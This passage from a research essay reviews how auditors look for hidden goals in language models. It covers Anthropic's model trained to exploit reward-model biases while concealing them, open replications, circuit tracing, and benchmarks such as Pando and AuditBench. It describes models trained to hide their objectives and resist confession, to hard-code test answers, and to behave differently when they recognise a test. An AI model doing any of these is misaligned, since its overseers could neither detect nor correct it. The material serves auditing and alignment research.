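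The finished model also acted on the five held-out biases, including the rhyme about the poem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model added this rhyme about 85% of the time in response to one request for a poem, although nobody had trained it to.

### Habit or goal?

The model's use of the held-out biases looks like the switch between proxies that the substitution criterion requires. Each bias is a proxy that works in one kind of conversation. Adding chocolate doesn't help when the user wants a poem, so the model used a different bias to get a high score. A pricing model would have to be retrained to switch proxies, but the language model had already learned about all 52 biases from the documents, so it could use an unrewarded one without further changes to its weights. The criterion therefore applies to the finished model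 as well as to the process that trained it.

The criterion also requires that the replacement have little in common with the proxy except its link to the target. Anthropic argues that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that they all score highly. But the same set of documents also describes them all, so training might have taught the model to act out whatever those documents describe, regardless of the score.

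One experiment in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these explanations. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Over Haiku's training, the gap between how often it followed the reward model's preferences and how often it followed the others grew by 11 percentage points. The effect is modest, but hard to explain if the model was only acting out the original documents.

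### Four teams and one hidden goal

Anthropic gave the model to four teams of researchers who didn't know its goal or how it had acquired that goal. Each team first investigated freely, then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that these three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies.

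When auditors talked to the model, they found plenty of odd behaviour but little explanation for it. Asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model gave the vague answer that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Indirect methods worked better. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and when auditors started its answer in the style of a private note, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

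Teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list or ask the model for everything it had learned about them.

The best-performing team found these documents after one researcher spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit tends to respond to one recognisable subject, which an auditor can identify by reading the texts that activate it most. Researchers also call these units "features", although they are not inputs. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the units that became active.

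Anthropic later found the same kind of documents from the same sentence using a search tool that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, without using the model. This gave a simpler explanation for the earlier result, which had looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was concealing. The researchers then tried a harder starting point, an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. The search tool returned only other recipes, but the active units included some for reward-model biases. The researchers switched those units on and off and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

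The omelette test is the best evidence that the analogy doesn't hold for every kind of audit. In that test, the internal units pointed to the grader, even though scores for the words in the request would have pointed to cooking.

The contest itself is weaker evidence. Only four teams competed, and the losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The task was also unusually easy in one respect, because someone had written the goal down. Even with an empty prompt, the model produced text about the biases 2.4% of the time. A goal that arose only from rewards might leave no document to find.

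### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and released the result for others to practise on. They used the same documents and again held out five biases. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other, here the one that exploited more biases. The model learned to exploit the held-out biases as well.

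Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model to copy the high-scoring answers. This increased the behaviours they trained but made the held-out ones rarer than before. An auditor who checked only the trained behaviours would have seen an increase in both models and missed that only one had learned something more general. The researchers suspect that imperfect filtering explains part of the difference. Some of the copied answers may have passed up a chance to exploit a held-out bias, which would have taught the model to do the same.

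The Llama model revealed less about reward-model biases than the original Haiku model. After training against hostile questioning, it almost never mentioned them, even when the questioner already had the list. Making Haiku write the user's side of a conversation had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and making it complete a third-person description of the assistant had done so in 11.4%. On Llama, both rates were close to zero.

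One unit in a sparse autoencoder still offered a clue. It became active where the model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging people to vote, and it also responded to the documents about the biases. In the original Llama, though, the unit responds mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, so no one would have been suspicious based on its usual meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind audit, so they can't say whether the unit would have led a team to the goal.

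### Replacement models and what they leave out

A list of active units does not show how they combine to produce an answer. Circuit tracing tries to show this with a kind of surrogate called a replacement model, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers that process the information at each word. Circuit tracing keeps the attention layers and replaces the others with millions of readable units. For each replaced layer,

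y = ŷ + e

Here y is the layer's real output, ŷ is the units' reconstruction of it, and e is the error. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on active units. The penalty keeps the explanation short enough to read but limits how closely ŷ can match y.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model on words that the original had predicted correctly but without great confidence. The replacement chose the same word, or piece of a word, half the time. For yes-or-no loan decisions, matching the original half the time could be no better than tossing a coin. The same rate is more impressive when a model has thousands of words to choose from, but it still leaves half the cases unexplained.

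To explain a particular answer, the researchers add the errors back as separate terms, called error nodes, which makes the output match the original exactly. The match would be exact however poor the reconstruction was, so fidelity no longer measures the quality of the explanation. The error nodes affect the answer, but nobody can read them or trace what caused them.

The bank's surrogate had a similar gap, since the few applicants it got wrong were those who would have revealed the difference between groups. Error nodes are at least visible, and researchers can measure their influence. In one published example, researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output through readable units back to the prompt. But an auditor can't tell whether the remaining 39% contains something trivial or the step that serves a hidden goal. In another example, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled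 spelling and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

A replacement can also match the original without working the same way, much as a decision tree can use income to imitate a model that uses zip code. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a model that solves a task in two steps and a replacement that reproduces its output perfectly in one step. The paper argues that the penalty on active units encourages such shortcuts. Circuit tracing also takes the attention layers' behaviour as given. When a model correctly chose 1945 from a multiple-choice list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the trace showed how it produced the answer's letter but not how it had identified 1945 as correct.

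Researchers therefore treat these traces as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Anthropic's hidden-goal model and found a unit for the invented biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same questions as plain text, without dialogue formatting, the unit was active in only one. One would expect this pattern from a goal that stays constant across conversations, and an auditor who compared dialogues only with each other could easily have overlooked it.

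They then suppressed this unit and several related ones.

| Behaviour | Training | Normal rate | Rate with the units suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a rhyme about the poem | Held out | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentioning 911 after a question about law schools | Held out | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | Trained | 56% | 0% |

When the model recommended chocolate for a soup, by contrast, the strongest influences came from ordinary cooking units and did not pass through the bias units. Training had apparently created a direct habit of recommending chocolate alongside the more general goal, although suppressing the bias units still changed the answer to "vegetables". Behaviours held out of training are better evidence of a goal because training could not have made them habits.

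Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. If it found nothing wrong with a model, they would treat that as very modest evidence of safety.

### Easier and harder than auditing for race

An auditor inside an AI company can have access to the model's weights and training data, which insurers usually keep secret for their own models. The auditor can run the same conversation thousands of times, changing one word, or suppress an internal unit to see what happens. An outside auditor may be able to do little more than send messages, like the team that failed.

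Retraining is harder because a large language model costs far more to train than a pricing model. An auditor also can't decide, once a model is finished, which behaviours its developer should have held out. Anthropic's researchers could use held-out biases because they had planned the goal before they trained the model.

Discrimination law lists protected attributes, but nobody has a complete list of the goals a model should not have. An insurance auditor may also know some customers' race, whereas no one has a set of ordinary chatbot conversations labeled to show where a hidden goal affected the answer. Model organisms can provide such labels, but only for the goals that researchers thought to build in.

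Goals also have no agreed measure comparable to the price gap in dollars. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under assumptions that language models are unlikely to meet, such as that the agent always chooses the best action for achieving its goal.

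In their own experiment, they had a language model move through a grid to a target square, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. It might have treated the key as a second goal or followed a habit from other puzzles in which keys matter, and these counts don't show which.

Recent models also often recognise that they are being tested (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*), so they may behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use.

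### Does a goal add anything to a list of behaviours?

A sceptic could say that talk of goals adds nothing, because a long enough list of facts, such as that the model puts chocolate in recipes and rhymes after poems, would describe it completely. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a related doubt in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only shows how well a chosen formal model fits the system. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger, and its path fits all three goals.

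The usual reply is that knowing a model's goal helps to predict its behaviour in new conditions. Someone with only a list of the 47 trained behaviours would have had no reason to expect a rhyme after a poem, but a person who had read the documents and knew that the model sought high scores could have predicted it. That is a good reason to talk about goals, whether or not the model has anything like a human desire.

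The held-out behaviours do not distinguish between two similar goals, "do whatever reward models favour" and "do whatever those documents describe". Both goals predict those behaviours, but they differ in what they predict for preferences that the model first meets in a conversation. Haiku's 11-point change supports the broader goal. Sheshadri and colleagues found only a small difference for Llama, with largely overlapping margins of error, so the narrower goal may describe it better. If a developer corrected the reward model and told the chatbot that chocolate no longer raised its score, a chatbot with the broader goal should stop adding chocolate to omelettes, while one with the narrower goal might continue.

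## What audits have found in language models with hidden rules and objectives

Anthropic's blind audit involved four teams and one model, too few to show which tools work in general. In 2026, researchers ran much larger tests on models in which they had planted a rule or habit. They replaced the human auditors with language models, which can repeat an audit many times without retaining the answer.

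### Recovering a planted rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most like an audit of a pricing model. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, and the fields include brand, colour, price and horsepower. Each model learned a decision tree that used one to four of the fields, so the researchers knew which ones mattered.

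A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each decision. Another third learned to give a false reason, citing only fields that the rule did not use. The rest had no training in explaining their decisions.

The auditor saw ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote its best guess at the rule. Another language model then applied that guess to 90 further cases. The score is the share of those 90 cases on which the resulting decisions matched the audited model's. This is the same measure as fidelity, with the written rule as the surrogate.

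Zhong and colleagues varied the explanations because a tool can seem useful when the auditor could have learned as much by asking the model. They prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D is the set of examples, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I is the amount of information W gives about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If I is zero, even a perfect auditor can't use the tool to predict Y any better.

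One tool was gradient attribution, applied to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". A field's attribution score was the sum of its words' scores. Relevance patching modifies the gradient calculation as it works backwards through the network.

Other auditors received labelled units from a sparse autoencoder, or the results of circuit tracing.

| What the auditor had | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
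|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and gradient scores | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder units | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanation was missing or false, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy. When the explanation was true, reading it worked better than any tool.

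Attribution helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues measured how well an auditor found the fields with an F1 score, which rises when the auditor names fields in the rule and falls when the auditor names extra ones. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. The auditor often identified which fields mattered but not the exact thresholds, such as the price above which the model refused to buy.

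The gradient methods probably did better because their scores depend on how the model uses a field, whereas an internal unit for "price" may be active just because the text mentions a price. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients, and about 2% or less for the sparse autoencoder methods.

This is good evidence that attribution can be useful when a model's own account is unreliable. But the rules were simple, and accuracy still fell quickly as they included more fields. For rules with four fields, relevance patching reached 60.8% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the ten decisions alone. Guessing would be right about half the time. The auditor also had to work with ten random cases. Someone free to question the model would probably learn more by changing one field at a time than from any of these tools.

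### Whether the test involves proxies

*Pando* probably does not test proxies. Zhong and colleagues draw each numeric field at random from its whole range, apparently without regard to the other fields, so a new BMW is as likely to cost $5,000 as $100,000. If the fields are independent, none can serve as a proxy for another. The rules also use at most four fields, all of them in the input, which makes them much easier to find by attribution than Model 2's 25 small charges.

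A modified version of another scenario could test proxies. In that scenario, the model judges whether a request violates policy, and the fields include whether the system is in evaluation or deployment, how strict the oversight is, and whether logging is on. Researchers could make the oversight and logging fields match the deployment field in most cases, remove the deployment field, and train the model on decisions that depend on deployment. Accurate attribution scores would then point to oversight and logging, and the auditor would still have to work out what those fields stood for.

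In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models to act on forbidden attributes by choosing low doses for Asian patients, diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, or recommending aggressive treatment for young people. The case descriptions state the patient's race, sex or age, so the models could read these attributes directly, like an insurer's model that has a race column.

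Wang and colleagues audited 163 of these models. Auditors who could only talk to a model did better when its written reasoning mentioned the attribute (correlation 0.79). Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with the race bias, but one of them made auditors worse at finding the age bias. A model that relies on a proxy might never mention the attribute, and the auditor would then lose the most useful clue.

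### Finding a behaviour without a list of suspects

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing without a list of ten fields to choose from, which is how most auditors of chatbots work. They used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and planted each of 14 behaviours in four of them. Some models flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

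Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All of them were then trained not to confess. Half were trained only to copy evasive answers, while the rest were also shown examples of confessions to avoid.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. This is generous because nobody in a real audit can tell which of the ten is correct.

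With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Similar tools made the audited model write the user's messages (53.2%) or forced it to begin its answer with chosen words (51.6%). Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the auditor underused them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.

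Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. For example, an auditor can give it the activity recorded while the other model processes a sentence and ask what that activity represents.

The effect of the tools depended on how the audited model had learned its behaviour. For models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, the five tools raised average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations and then on evasive answers, average success was about 34% with or without the tools. For models with the stronger training against confession, the tools reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

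A tool can make an audit worse by sending the auditor after false leads. One of the five tools adjusts a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, but the adjusted models' answers often described faults the models did not have. Audits using this tool succeeded only 22.3% of the time overall.

Other tools gave useful clues. In models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, the auditor found the hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active units for AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded eight times. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two of the prompt-writing tools.

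A clue helps only if the auditor follows it up. In an audit of a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers, one of the active units corresponded to the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded answers.

The bias towards Anthropic researchers is closer to the proxy problem, because the model behaves normally until a particular cue appears. None of the internal tools helped to find it. But when the auditor used the helper to make the model write users' messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then ran an intervention test, comparing the model's answers to people from different AI companies. The auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts for one model and 14 of 16 for another.

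*AuditBench* did not include feature attribution, which scores each word in a prompt by its influence on the answer, so it is not evidence for or against that method. These scores might have shown which words made an answer so positive, but only after the auditor had found a prompt that triggered the bias.

### The same behaviour, trained in differently

These results raise the possibility that internal tools detect traces of the training method more than the behaviour itself. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues investigated this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) using models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing military subjects.

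Researchers trained 61 small models using seven methods. Some models learned from conversations or documents, and others from pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into data the developer had used to train the model originally. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

The tools' success still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. The realistic method usually produced some of the hardest models to read. Researchers had expected that mixing in unrelated training data would hide a quirk, but it had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the quirk became harder to find in two, easier in two, and stayed about as hard to find in four.

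Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models to copy the answers of models that had a quirk. The copies showed their quirks about as often as the originals did, but auditors using activation oracles identified the quirk only 16.3% of the time in the copies, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained originals. For copies of models that had learned from pairs of answers, the rate was 5.6%.

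One possible explanation is that unnatural training texts leave a recognisable trace inside a model. A copy is trained only on the ordinary-looking answers of a model that was trained on those texts. If so, an auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model has learned little, because nobody knows which of these test models it most resembles.

The tools also worked best when auditors could compare a model with a version from before it learned the quirk. A developer may have earlier versions of a commercial model, but often cannot tell which are free of the unwanted behaviour.

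Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the results. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method. The originals had scored 14% below the untrained model on a test of general conversation, and retraining recovered much of the loss. Models whose general abilities improved more also tended to show more improvement with the logit lens, a tool that converts a model's internal activity partway through the calculation into the words it would predict at that point. This correlation is a reason not to treat *Pando*'s negative findings as final, though it does not prove that the damage caused the poor results.

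### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied only behaviour that had not been planted. Their procedure, CHIVE, looks for odd answers to real users' requests, then edits each request to find what caused the answer.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the results in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Gemma had relied on the names, which usually indicate what a function does but were misleading here.

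Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test internal tools. An auditor read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To exclude borderline cases, they counted the claim that an edit would have this effect as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was 15 or less.

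The auditor could consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in sentences. None of these tools improved its AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, which was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. Results were similar for a second audited model. Of two other auditors, one gained nothing from the tools and the other did considerably worse with two of them.

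The tools changed the auditor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder mostly made the auditor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only three (0.6%).

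In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which is the name of a famous streamer and was also the default value in an unrelated tool's description elsewhere in the prompt. The internal descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the auditor concluded that Gemma had chosen one as an example. The original conversation alone couldn't show whether Gemma had done this or copied the default value, but changing that value eliminated the behaviour, which meant that Gemma had copied it.

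Asking the audited model what caused its behaviour also has limits. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of these experiments, which made them much better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same results did just as well, so the improvement is not evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

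All three tools tested only read internal activity, so these results do not count against gradient attribution or circuit tracing. The auditor also could not change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The test also leaves out behaviour that has no clear cause in the prompt, where internal tools might be most useful.

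### When a college name stands in for race

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a case closer to a prohibited objective pursued through a proxy. They asked several language models whether to interview job applicants, and changed the names on the applications to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

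In simple versions of the test, the models showed very little bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. Where the models were biased, they favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men.

The researchers also removed the names and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). They paired Howard with Georgetown and Morehouse with Emory, and the colleges in each pair were in the same city and had broadly similar academic standing. The applications didn't state race, but the models could still infer it from the college and treat applicants differently.

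Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem, because it contained neutral-sounding justifications for the decisions. Feature attribution might have given the college a high score, but an employer may consider where people studied, so the score alone would not show that the college was a proxy for race.

A college name may also suggest prestige or particular subjects. To find out whether race was involved, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activity. They first took a separate set of invented cases and calculated the average activity for each racial group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction u associated with race. They then moved the activity for every applicant to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

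v′ = v + (b − v · u)u

Here v is the original activity, v′ is the edited activity and b is the midpoint. The product v · u measures how far the activity lies along the race direction. After the edit, this value equals b for every applicant, so the model can no longer use it to tell them apart.

The edit significantly reduced the bias associated with colleges, even though the invented cases came from a different dataset. This is fairly strong evidence that the college name affected decisions partly through something the model also associates with race. In every test, editing for race and sex kept bias below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The editing had little effect on most models' general knowledge, but scores for the Gemma 3 models fell by 1% to 3.7%.

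The method resembles the audit in which Adler and colleagues removed information about a protected attribute from every column, but it works inside the model. It has a similar weakness, because it removes only what appears along one direction, and a model could represent race in a more complicated way. The direction might also encode something correlated with race, such as family income, so the edit does not prove that race alone was responsible.

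### Reading, experimenting and editing

The case for experiments on behaviour is strong because they directly measure whether the output changes when one thing changes, which is what an auditor wants to know. They also need no access to the model's internals, and they can be cheap. A full CHIVE investigation of one behaviour cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model.

But badly designed experiments can give misleading results. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a popular system in which one language model invents a situation to test another. Other models then score the conversation from 1 to 10 for an unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on impossible programming tasks.

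The scores depended heavily on what the researchers gave the auditor to read. In one case, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor had records of the audited model's past performance on a related test. A summary of that test alone produced most of the increase. In another case, giving the auditor a real software project to draw on reduced the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The effects were much less consistent for the other two behaviours the researchers studied.

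A low score from one version of such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model will not cheat. The hiring study had a similar problem, even though it compared matched applicants, because simple prompts elicited very little of the bias that appeared with realistic ones.

Defenders of internal tools argue that these tools are mainly useful for suggesting ideas, which auditors can then test by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. Without mentioning the cause, they described each behaviour to two Claude models released before the cases were published. In at least 60% of attempts, the models named the cause among their first three guesses.

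That weakens the argument when an auditor has already noticed the behaviour. It applies less well when nobody has seen the behaviour yet, as with the bias against AI regulation in *AuditBench*, where internal units helped the auditor choose a subject to ask about. Even in that case, varied prompts worked better than the sparse autoencoder, so an auditor with limited time should probably start with prompts.

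Editing a model's internal activity has worked better than reading it. The hiring study used an edit to test whether a college name was acting partly through race, and Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they suppressed the units for reward-model biases. In both cases, though, the researchers already suspected a specific influence, and they could find the part of the model to change by using examples that differed in race or documents that described the biases.

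Auditors cannot always isolate the cause of a behaviour by changing the prompt. For example, a model may behave well because it has recognised a test, without ever mentioning this. Making the prompt more realistic may also change the task, so a change in behaviour would have more than one possible explanation. Editing the model's internals could help if the auditor had found a reliable representation of "this is a test" and checked that suppressing it did not make the model less capable in general.
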